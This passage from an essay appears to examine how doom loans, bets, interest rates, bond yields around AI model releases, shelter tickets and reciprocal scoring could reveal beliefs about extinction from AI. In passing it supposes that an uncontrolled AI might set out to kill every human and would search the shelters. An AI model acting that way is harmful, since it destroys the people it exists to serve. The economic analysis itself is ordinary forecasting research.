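*Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of a bet that pays the believer $100 now in exchange for $200 in ten years. Its cash flows are exactly those of a 7.18% loan with all the interest deferred to the end. Banks have long offered similar loans, called balloon loans, on which the borrower pays little or nothing until a large final payment.

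In a comment on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI himself and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans secured on his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose some of the collateral. He would have owed about €14,200 at 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%, when Grilo's loan fell due. He instead agreed to repay Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, which is about €3,300 to €5,800 more even before inflation. In return, he did not have to put up collateral, and the loan attracted a good deal of attention.

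The formula in the previous section gives the wrong answer for people with better access to credit. Someone who can borrow freely at 4% should refuse a doom loan at 6%, even if they are nearly certain of doom. An asker who took the refusal as a sign of low risk would underestimate that person's probability of doom. An asker could also overestimate it, since someone with poor credit might accept a doom loan at 6% only because nobody else will lend to them so cheaply.

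### Who guarantees the repayment?

A borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to keep enough money to repay. Requiring them to set some aside would solve this but defeat the purpose of the loan.

To guarantee Grilo €20,000 after 3.67 years, Colbourn could put about €16,700 into an investment that reliably earned 5% above inflation. But he would receive only €10,000 from Grilo, so he would have €6,700 less to spend before the world ended. One commenter on Grilo's post objected to secured versions of the bet for this reason, and said Colbourn would do better to donate his own money directly.

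Securing only part of the debt doesn't help much. Grilo needed 60% of the repayment, or €12,000, to do as well as the stock market. To guarantee €12,000, the borrower would have to set aside about €10,000 today, which is the entire loan. The two amounts match because a repayment that leaves the lender as well off as investing must be worth as much today as the loan. So cash collateral that fully protects the lender leaves the borrower with nothing extra to spend.

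A house is more useful as collateral because the owner can keep living in it. One of Jones's readers on Econlib noted that a believer who takes out a mortgage has both the house and the money until the apocalypse. Another recommended a large balloon mortgage on remote rural land, and wondered whether survivalists were hedging their bets, since they don't seem to be deep in debt. But an owner who can mortgage a house to a sceptic can usually mortgage it to a bank, probably on better terms.

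Colbourn was willing to borrow up to $250,000 in this way and to sell a rental house if necessary to repay it. He had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a private contract against a house. Depending on the country, the contract might count as gambling, or as a mortgage that breaks the rules on interest rates and paperwork.

He also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the deadline. Both sides have to trust the third party, and the borrower still can't spend the money in the meantime. A blockchain program could replace the third party, but cryptocurrency prices swing so much that the borrower would have to deposit considerably more than they owed.

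That leaves reputation as the reason to repay. Colbourn said that he valued his public reputation more than the sums at stake, and Grilo accepted that, along with some private information about Colbourn's finances. A commenter doubted that this could work in general, because somebody who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed, and that money could help to save it, has an altruistic reason to spend everything and worry about their reputation only if people survive. Colbourn answered that burning the commons for short-term gain was how humanity had got into this danger. Grilo expected the risk to look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default.

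The 2025 template tries to make the promise more binding by treating it as a gift. The lender donates to a charity, and the borrower signs a deed promising conditional gifts in return. The lender, who isn't a lawyer, chose the deed as the most accessible option and does not claim that a court would certainly enforce it. Colbourn says trust is easier when both sides' payments go to charities, but the terms then depend partly on what each side thinks of the other's charity.

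Default risk distorts the estimate partly because wary lenders demand a higher repayment, which excludes believers with moderate estimates. On Jones's terms, a borrower with r = 5% who would owe $2 gains from the loan only if they put the chance of doom within 12 years above 10%. That threshold rises to 55% if the lender's distrust raises the repayment to $4. If only people above 55% accept, counting them reveals little about how many put the chance at 20%.

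A borrower who privately doubts they will repay has the opposite effect. In the 2017 bet, someone with r = 2% and a 30% chance of defaulting even if people survive would find the loan worthwhile at an 8% chance of doom rather than 35%. Taking the terms at face value would then greatly overstate their belief in doom. People who believe most strongly in doom may also be the least likely to save for repayment, so a lender who screens out bad risks could screen out the most sincere borrowers.

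### What else the terms measure

The participants have been unusually open about why they bet, and their reasons mostly have little to do with expected repayments.

Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had a perfect public betting record. Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had asked for the bet to exploit this pattern, since Caplan winning would mean that the world survived. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". It seems to have been at least half a joke, and $100 over 13 years was not much to pay for one.

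Colbourn's main motive was to show that he was serious and to persuade others to take the danger seriously. He would have preferred to bet against someone hostile to the whole idea of AI risk, and he thought a smaller bet would attract less notice because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He also believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and he hoped that his risky investments would return more than 200% over the period if people survived.

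The formula fails when the borrower hopes for high returns. Someone who expects to triple their money in under four years should be willing to borrow at 21% even if they think AI is harmless. The belief about donations has the same effect. Both raise r so far that the break-even belief falls below zero, so we can't infer p from the loan.

Colbourn's own statements fit this. He told readers he saw about a 50% chance that doom would spare him from ever having to repay. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, which puts the chance of extinction before the deadline slightly below 50%. If he valued money equally now and later, he would expect to lose slightly on the bet. His other reasons for borrowing evidently made up for that.

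One commenter complained that people who make losing bets for publicity weaken betting as evidence of what anyone believes. That seems right when trying to infer a probability from a bet's terms. Publicity, impatience and high expected returns all encourage people to borrow even when their p is below the break-even figure, which makes their belief look higher than it is. The same caution applies to lenders, since a public bet also promotes a sceptic's views.

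The small stakes add to the problem. A well-paid person would hardly notice losing a $100 bet, so even a slight benefit from publicity can outweigh any gain or loss from the odds. Larger bets would help but would make collateral more important.

### Which event do these loans cover?

The 2017 agreement specifies an AI that humans do not control, so Caplan would officially win if a person deliberately used a controlled AI to kill everyone. But nobody can collect a bet after extinction, so the cause makes no financial difference. Caplan said he would happily have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. A doom loan therefore reflects the combined risk of extinction from AI, nuclear war and everything else, which makes it likely to overstate the AI risk.

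Whether the borrower must repay depends on how the agreement defines survival. If a disaster killed 90% of people, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan $200, because humans would remain on the surface. Colbourn would owe nothing more under the 2025 deed, because fewer than a billion people would be alive. Colbourn's chance of keeping the money from the deed could therefore be much higher than the chance of extinction.

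Money could also lose its value in a utopia where AI makes everything people want practically free. Repaying $200 would then be no sacrifice. *Loans are bets on doom* observes that this utopia and extinction look the same to someone deciding whether to borrow. A person who expected only the utopia might take the loan, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they feared extinction.

An older bet shows how a condition can make the terms more informative. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives anyway. Ignoring interest, he gains if the chance of both happening is below 1%. Even with 25 years of interest at 5%, that limit rises only to about 3%, so his patience matters much less than in the 2017 bet. But the terms don't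 show whether he accepted because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build it.

### Should people who expect doom be deep in debt?

Caplan argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. *Betting on AI risk* discusses a related challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks why people who believe this so strongly don't act on it in the markets. A common answer is that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and getting rich. That was a good bet on AI becoming important, but it isn't evidence that they expected extinction.

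Caplan's argument is much stronger against someone who puts the risk at 90% than against someone who puts it at 20%. Consider a person planning two decades of spending, who earns the same in each and can save or borrow without interest. Suppose each doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their well-being. With no risk, they would spend equally in each decade. With a 20% chance of dying before the second, they should spend about 11% more in the first than they would with no risk. That comes to roughly a year's income, and many people could find most of it by saving less for retirement. At 90%, they should spend about 82% more, which for most people would mean enormous debts.

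Some people also have little use for extra money before the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote in *How can I bet on short timelines* that money was valuable to him only before the "point of no return", after which nobody could prevent a catastrophe. A bet that paid later was worth almost nothing to him. If he wanted money upfront, a low-interest bank loan would be better than a doom loan. But he had little reason to take out a bank loan either, because he didn't need more money for his research unless it was a very large amount.

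Timing is another good reason to avoid debt. Somebody who expects doom around 2029 might borrow until 2030 and lose their home, even if extinction follows in 2032 and their forecast was nearly right. Debt can also cause trouble before the loan is due. Colbourn pointed out that someone who borrows against their investments may have to sell them after a 50% fall in prices.

A third reply is that people should plan for the futures in which they survive, since savings matter only in those. This is partly right, but it can't justify saving as if there were no danger, because the calculation above already includes survival, weighted at 80% or 10% depending on the belief. The reply is more convincing for someone who wants to reduce the risk and thinks they would campaign less effectively if they were bankrupt.

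Habit probably explains a lot as well. Most people copy the financial behaviour of those around them, and somebody who empties their pension may lose the trust of the officials they want to persuade. Even people who learn they have a fatal illness tend to change their everyday spending surprisingly little. A professor who says doom is 99% likely and still pays into a pension may sincerely believe the forecast but fail to act on it consistently.

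Refusing one of these bets shows very little about how likely someone thinks doom is. Caplan's 2026 terms are a bad deal for anyone who thinks the chance of doom before 2030 is below about 40% and has no special use for the money. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, so most of them should refuse. An observer who took their refusal as disbelief would badly underestimate the risk they see. The real interest rate has also risen from 5.5% in 2017 to at least 19% in 2026, so believers would need to be far more worried than in 2017 to accept. Caplan suggests that they should nonetheless find the 2026 offer more attractive because AI has advanced so quickly.

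### A test on people who expected the end in two weeks

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) is the closest thing to a proper experiment. The American broadcaster Harold Camping had predicted that the Last Judgment would begin on 21 May 2011 and that money would be useless afterwards. In the two weeks before that date, the researchers approached 23 of his followers and 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a day of judgment but don't claim to know when.

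The researchers showed each person amounts from $1 to $500, payable in four weeks, and asked which they would rather have than $5 that day. A coin toss decided whether the choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random and paid the person whichever option they had chosen for that amount. Because the draw was random, nobody could gain by misstating the smallest later amount they would accept.

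The median Adventist would wait for $7 rather than take $5 immediately. All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately to $500 after the predicted date, and the exception wanted at least $200 to wait. Using the Adventists' answers to account for ordinary impatience, Augenblick and colleagues calculated that the typical follower believed the prophecy had at least a 98.6% chance of coming true. This matched what most followers had said without any reward, so their unpaid answers were apparently sincere.

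The experiment avoided several problems with doom loans. Participants owed nothing, so there was no risk of default and no need for collateral. They also chose in private, which removed the publicity motive. Hanson thought it would be hard to separate patience from belief, but the Adventists provided an estimate of how patient similar people would be without the prophecy. The followers were still wrong, and paying them to be honest did not make them more accurate.

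Someone could copy the design by offering AI forecasters a choice between money now and a larger sum in ten years. This would work much less well than in 2011, because few AI forecasters are nearly certain of doom. A follower who would have wanted $7 if they gave the prophecy no chance would have wanted about $7.78 if they gave it a 10% chance. The Adventists' answers, which averaged about $20, varied by far more than 78 cents, so 23 people at 10% would have been indistinguishable from 23 at zero.

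The longer wait makes it harder to distinguish belief in doom from impatience. A forecaster with r = 5% who puts doom within ten years at 20% would want about $204 in ten years instead of $100 now. A forecaster who sees no risk but has r = 7.4% would want the same amount. To tell them apart, the asker would need a comparison group with the same patience, income prospects and access to credit, but no fear of AI.

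## Reading the risk from interest rates and refuge tickets

Hanson complained that a market in doom loans would reveal nothing but interest rates. That suggests looking at interest rates directly. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people have little reason to save if they expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. If savers in general believed either, long-term interest rates would be high.

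This method doesn't require anyone to answer a question, so nobody can slant an answer to frighten or reassure an official. It also avoids the main defect of an ordinary extinction market, where traders compare two payments that both arrive after the deadline. A saver compares money later with spending today, which is just as enjoyable even if extinction comes next year.

### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

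The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Consider someone who can either spend $100 today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. There are three reasons they might want a reward for waiting:

- They may simply prefer to have things sooner. Call this impatience i, as a yearly percentage.
- They may not be alive to spend the money. Let x be the probability that humanity goes extinct during the year.
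- They may be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Let g be the expected growth of their consumption, and a their aversion to uneven consumption. If a is 1, then 2% more consumption makes an extra dollar about 2% less valuable. If a is 2, it makes it about 4% less valuable.

Lending is worth exactly as much to them as spending when

(1 + r) × (1 − x) = (1 + i) × (1 + g)^a.

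For small percentages this is very close to

r = i + x + a × g,

or in words, real rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth). If the market rate were lower than this, people would save less and borrow more until borrowers had to offer a higher rate.

Economists call the version without a separate term for extinction the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the chance of death in impatience. In their example, impatience is 1% and a is 1, so a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. With growth still at 2%, an extinction risk of about 21% a year would raise the rate by the same amount. The 21% comes from the exact equation, because the approximation fails for percentages this large.

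### The same rate fits very different risks

The formula has four unknowns on one side and a single observed rate on the other. Each row below produces a real rate of 2.5%:

| Impatience | Aversion | Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 26% |
| 0% | 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 36% |

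None of these rows is absurd, so an official who sees a rate of 2.5% can't tell whether savers think there is no danger or a one-in-three chance of extinction within 30 years.

The real interest rate gives a rough upper limit on the yearly extinction risk that savers expect. If impatience and expected growth are at least zero, and nothing else pushes the rate down, a 2.5% rate means that savers put the yearly risk at 2.5% or less. That still allows a 53% chance of extinction over 30 years, but it excludes the most extreme views. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years implies a yearly risk of about 6.7%, and savers who expected that would demand a real rate above 6.7%.

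Small probabilities of extinction hardly affect the interest rate. A 5% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the years, adds only about 0.07 percentage points. Even the AI safety leaders' median of 25% would add only 0.4 points if spread the same way, but about 2.8 points to the ten-year rate if all the danger came within ten years. So interest rates could reveal a widespread belief that extinction is likely and close, but they can't help an official tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

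### Growth, death and saving

When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, real interest rates were low. The 30-year US rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They concluded that either AI would not transform the world within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if markets were wrong, US government bonds alone were mispriced by more than $1 trillion.

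Their longer paper from November 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tests whether expected growth raises rates. It uses inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, contrary to several earlier studies. The current version, from June 2026, keeps that finding for medium-term rates across countries. It also allows for uncertainty that could push rates down, and its appendix lists several economic models in which faster growth leaves rates unchanged or lowers them.

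All of this evidence is about growth. In 2023, Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how existential risk affects real interest rates and found essentially none. The extinction half of the argument therefore rests mainly on how individuals behave when they expect to die early.

People tend to save and invest more when they expect to live longer. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education in areas where a new AIDS treatment had raised life expectancy. In an experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after being told they would probably live longer than they thought. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less,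 but Chow and colleagues consider those studies weak.

This partly answers the objection that people who expect to die don't spend down their savings. The Malawians and the Huntington's patients had concrete information about their own bodies, whereas a forecast about AI is more abstract. The professor in the previous section who expects doom but still pays into a pension is probably not unusual. If many savers are like him, interest rates will understate the risk they perceive. On the other hand, people who expect only their own death may keep saving for their children, and they lose that reason if they expect their children to die too.

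### Where real rates stand, and what else moves them

The 30-year US real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He described this as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what 30% growth would produce. He also thought a more modest acceleration, to 5% growth, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

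The rate had therefore risen by 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022. If savers had no fear of extinction then, and growing fear of it caused the whole rise, they would now put the chance of extinction within 30 years at about 29%. But the rise has many other, more ordinary explanations.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. Their estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021, mostly by the end of 2023. News about US government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI model releases, and they also fell around meetings of the US central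 bank. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as weaker financial ties between countries or investment in clean energy.

AI can also raise rates without making people more afraid or more optimistic about their own income. A company that borrows billions to build data centres competes with other borrowers for the same savings. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that this puts upward pressure on US rates, though weaker housing investment offsets it for now. People who spend more because their shares have risen add to the pressure.

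Two features of the bonds also make their yields harder to interpret. Long-term yields include compensation for the risk that the bond's price will swing. US inflation-linked bonds also repay at least their original face value even if consumer prices fall, so if investors expected AI to make goods drastically cheaper, the quoted real yield on a newly issued bond would be lower than the real return they expected.

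### Bond yields around new AI models

Looking at short periods around AI news should remove some of these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It uses maturities from one to 30 years for ordinary bonds and two to 20 years for inflation-linked ones.

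Yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access.

To test whether the fall could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. In windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was statistically significant for every maturity of five years or more. After adjusting for the number of maturities tested, they found about a 4% probability of so large a movement by chance. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%, so the result depends somewhat on the window.

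Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved closer, but showed no significant change around the other 13. This makes it more likely that AI news caused the fall.

Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that they would rise if faster AI progress made investors more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the fall implies that an average release reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the model sets aversion to uneven consumption at 2.

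Falling fear of extinction is unlikely to explain much of this. A drop of 0.098 points per release adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases. Unless fear rose again between releases, investors must have started with a yearly probability of extinction of at least 2.9%, which alone would have put the real rate well above its late-2022 level of 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the numbers are surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

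They also have a test that separates extinction from other explanations. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction should move their prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. But among bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. A change in the probability of extinction, or of an equally drastic utopia, therefore can't explain all of the movement in prices, and the test can't show how much it does explain.

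Good news about AI can lower yields in other ways too. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so want to save more. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting such AI would push rates up. Reasonable differences in assumptions can therefore change even whether a model predicts higher or lower rates.

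Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth from AI would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and say they can't tell from their data why yields fall. Even that conclusion depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of models that anyone can download. When he included both open and closed models, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

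### How fear of a smaller disaster can hide fear of extinction

The Ramsey rule ignores people who save because they are afraid of becoming poor. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it pushes rates down.

Suppose that a is 1 and savers see a 1% yearly chance that AI will halve everyone's consumption without killing anyone. A saved dollar would be worth twice as much to them if consumption halved, so this risk makes saving about 1% more attractive and lowers the real rate by about one percentage point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about one point. Savers who see both risks should therefore accept the same rate as savers who see neither, even though they see a 26% chance of extinction over 30 years.

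The ceiling described earlier fails if savers also fear smaller disasters. Chow and colleagues accept that such disasters probably lower real rates. Their best reply is that growth of 30% or a very high risk of extinction should outweigh most other influences. Andrews and Farboodi add that changes in uncertainty about consumption seem to explain little of the movement in rates around AI releases, but that finding covers only changes over a few weeks and doesn't measure how much precautionary saving there was to begin with.

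### Who would correct a mistaken rate?

Chow and colleagues' argument also assumes that someone has a reason to correct the market. A trader who thinks others underestimate extinction can borrow inflation-linked bonds, sell them, and buy them back after real yields rise. A 30-year bond that pays only at the end loses about a quarter of its value if its yield rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, so the profit could be large.

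But the trader profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Like the Manifold market that closes early, the trade therefore rewards people for predicting opinion. Meanwhile, the position costs interest and may lose money for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession that pushes yields down.

The alternative is to borrow cheaply and spend the money now, as Chow and colleagues suggest. That doesn't require anyone else to change their mind, but banks will only lend so much, and most people can't borrow at a rate close to the government's.

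Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a small, well-informed group has little influence on the price. If people who own 1% of the wealth put the yearly risk of extinction at 10% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average is 0.1%, and the real interest rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. That average would be reasonable if the other investors had considered the question carefully, but pension fund managers can hold billions in bonds without ever having thought about extinction.

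Rising rates also do not show whether the worried traders were right. A new 30-year real bond that pays only at the end would cost about 29% less at the March 2026 yield than at the late 2022 yield, so someone who bet on higher rates when the essay appeared could have made good money, whether rates rose because of AI, government debt or something else.

### AI share prices

The share prices of AI companies are hard to interpret as forecasts of extinction. Expecting extinction should lower them, because it would make the shares worthless, whereas expecting rapid growth might raise them. Chow and colleagues point out that even the effect of growth is unclear, because the higher interest rates that come with it reduce the present value of future profits.

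Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who fear that AI will take their jobs and make them poorer. They buy AI shares as partial insurance, since those shares would do well in that case. In the model, if the chance of such an upheaval is 1% per period, AI shares have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. The extra value shrinks as the upheaval becomes more likely to cause extinction, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that another of its results is wrong as stated, but this one follows from a short calculation.

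The premium on AI shares doesn't measure the risk of extinction. A small premium could mean that investors think a dramatic upheaval is unlikely, or that they think one is likely and expect it to kill everyone. High prices aren't reassuring either, because investors who see a large chance of displacement may pay them even if they also see a substantial chance of extinction.

### Tickets to a refuge

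Hanson proposed creating an asset whose price would depend more directly on disaster. Someone would build and stock a shelter, then sell tradable tickets for places in it. Unlike a YES share in an extinction market, which would pay out only after its owner had died, a ticket improves its owner's chance of surviving. A place in a working shelter would also still be valuable to survivors after the disaster.

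A ticket valid for one year is worth q × s × V to its holder, where q is the probability of a disaster that would kill them outside the shelter, s is the chance that the shelter would save them, and V is the amount they would pay to survive for certain. If s is 50% and V is $5 million, a price of $2,500 implies that q is 0.1%. If V is $1 million, the same price implies that q is 0.5%. The price alone is therefore a poor estimate of the risk, especially when there are few places and the richest buyers set the price.

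Changes in the price are more useful. If a ticket's price doubles in a month while the shelter and the likely buyers stay the same, the perceived risk has probably doubled. Price changes also give people who never intend to use the shelter a reason to look for early signs of danger. A speculator who buys at $2,500 and sells at $10,000 after others become alarmed profits before the disaster, while money is still useful.

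Ticket prices can't reflect the risk of an event that kills everyone, including the people in the shelter. In that case s is zero, so the ticket is worthless however likely the event is. An AI that set out to kill every human would presumably search the shelters. Prices also wouldn't reflect the risk of a disaster that struck before ticket holders could reach the shelter, or one that left the surface uninhabitable for longer than the supplies lasted.

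Suppose buyers think there is a 0.2% yearly risk of a pandemic from which the shelter would save half the ticket holders, and a 1% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from which it would save nobody. With V at $5 million, a ticket is worth $5,000. The pandemic risk accounts for all of that, even though the AI risk is five times larger.

How much this matters depends on how the question defines extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the threshold at 5,000 survivors, so if the only people left were 1,000 in a shelter, that would count as extinction, and their tickets would have been extremely valuable. Ticket prices could therefore carry information about the risk of extinction in that sense, as long as the shelter had a real chance of working.

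Refuge tickets would also be valuable in a nuclear war that left billions alive, so their price could overstate the risk of extinction even while failing to reflect the worst AI scenarios. And if buyers doubt that the guards will honour tickets when a crowd is at the gate, the price will be too low regardless of how likely disaster is.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on existential risk, objected that such markets would correct errors only weakly. Ordinary markets become more accurate partly because traders who are often wrong lose money and influence. In these markets, a decade without a disaster is only weak evidence about whose estimate was better, as it was for the forecasters in the first section. Meanwhile, the more worried traders spend more on tickets, so they slowly lose money whether or not their estimates were too high. Traders who underestimate the risk lose out only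 when the disaster happens, and most of them are dead by then.

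## Scoring forecasters against another group: reciprocal and proxy scoring

Interest rates and ticket prices can be used without asking anyone for a forecast, but too many other things affect them. Another approach is to ask people for forecasts and pay them immediately, based on how their forecasts compare with other people's. Immediate payment removes the incentive to report a zero chance of extinction, which arises when only survivors can spend the money. However, forecasters may then report what they expect others to say instead of what they believe.

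### Two groups that predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple way to score forecasters against another group. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both groups the same question. Each forecaster's pay depends on how close their answer is to the other group's median.

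For a question about extinction from AI by 2100, an organiser could pay each forecaster $100 × (1 − the squared gap between their forecast and the other group's median). If that median is 4%, a forecaster who says 4% gets $100, one who says 10% gets $99.64, and one who says zero gets $99.84. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered.

Losing 16 cents is a small penalty for reporting zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out a plan for using the method on extinction, and recommends a logarithmic scoring rule because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the organiser used such a rule and treated the other group's median as the true probability, the penalty for reporting zero would be unlimited whenever that median was above zero.

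Reciprocal scoring should reward honesty because a forecaster's best guess at the other group's median should be her own belief. If she believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 4%, she must think they have missed something. She has no reason to think so if they are as skilled and hard-working as she is and have seen the same evidence. Each of those conditions can fail, and most of the design is meant to make them hold.

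### Laziness, collusion and private evidence

Karger and colleagues illustrate laziness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, agreement on any of these answers is stable. For example, if two say zero, the third can win only by saying zero too.

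The proposed solution is to include someone who always does the work, such as Anna. If Bob and Charlie know that someone like her is taking part, they must do the work too to match her. But this also requires that people who do the work arrive at the same answer, which is doubtful for questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament described below, superforecasters and AI experts had four months to discuss the question, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight.

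Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputation, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and holding a competition within each team for the best written reasoning. To prevent friends on opposite teams from agreeing on their answers, the organiser can keep team membership secret, monitor how people reason, use more than two teams, or score each forecaster against a random member of another team.

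Private evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others know. To score well, she should ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it, since it won't affect their median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

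The calculation depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding the article. If the chance is 1%, a team of 50 misses it about 60% of the time. Even at 10%, a team of a dozen, the size Karger and colleagues used in their trial, would miss it 28% of the time. The person who finds it also has to convince enough teammates to move the median. That may be impossible for an employee of an AI company who has seen an alarming test of an unreleased model and isn't free to discuss it.

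A forecaster may also think that the other team is biased. Karger and colleagues answer that people with excellent records are unlikely to be biased, and superforecasters have been well calibrated on subjects as varied as elections and pandemics. But nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so a forecaster who is worried about extinction can respect the other team's record and still expect its answer to be too low.

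### Proxy scoring

Reciprocal scoring is a version of proxy scoring, in which the organiser scores forecasts against a stand-in for the truth. The stand-in could be the average of all the forecasts, or the forecast of a separate panel that doesn't have to predict anyone else's forecasts. Lehmann reports that the inventors of proxy scoring rules acknowledged that the rules are not fully incentive-compatible, and recommended them mainly for ordinary forecasting.

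Under a Brier rule, a forecaster does best to report the average value she expects the proxy to take. Even if the proxy is quite inaccurate, honesty is still her best policy as long as she can't predict the direction of its error. But if she believes 10% and expects the proxy to be 2%, she does best to report 2%. Reporting 10% instead would cost her 64 cents on the $100 scale.

A computer game from 2004 illustrates the problem. Two players looked at the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Games like this can at best reveal what everybody already knows.

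An average or median of many forecasts is a better target than one partner's answer. It is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. If several people have evidence like hers, it will also reflect some of that evidence, which reduces the lynx problem but does not remove it.

### How far reports shrink towards the public view

Karger and colleagues support their scheme with a formal model in which forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Each forecaster has one piece of private evidence and cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared view and consider every possible answer equally likely until they see their evidence, whereas people who forecast extinction from AI have usually seen several published estimates already.

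The model gives a different answer if forecasters have an informative common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same belief before receiving their private evidence. Let m be this public estimate and s the estimate that one forecaster's private evidence points to. If her private evidence deserves a weight of w, her honest belief is

b = (1 − w)m + ws.

Let a be the share of her motivation that comes from the truth; the rest comes from the prize. Her best report is a × b plus (1 − a) times the average report she expects from the others. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock derive the same weighted average.

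To predict the others' reports, suppose that they give their private evidence a weight of k. She can't see that evidence, but her best guess is that it points, on average, to her own honest belief b. She therefore expects their average report to be (1 − k)m + kb. Putting this into her best report, the total weight on her own private evidence is aw + (1 − a)kw. If everybody reasons in the same way, this must equal k, and so

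k = aw / (1 − (1 − a)w).

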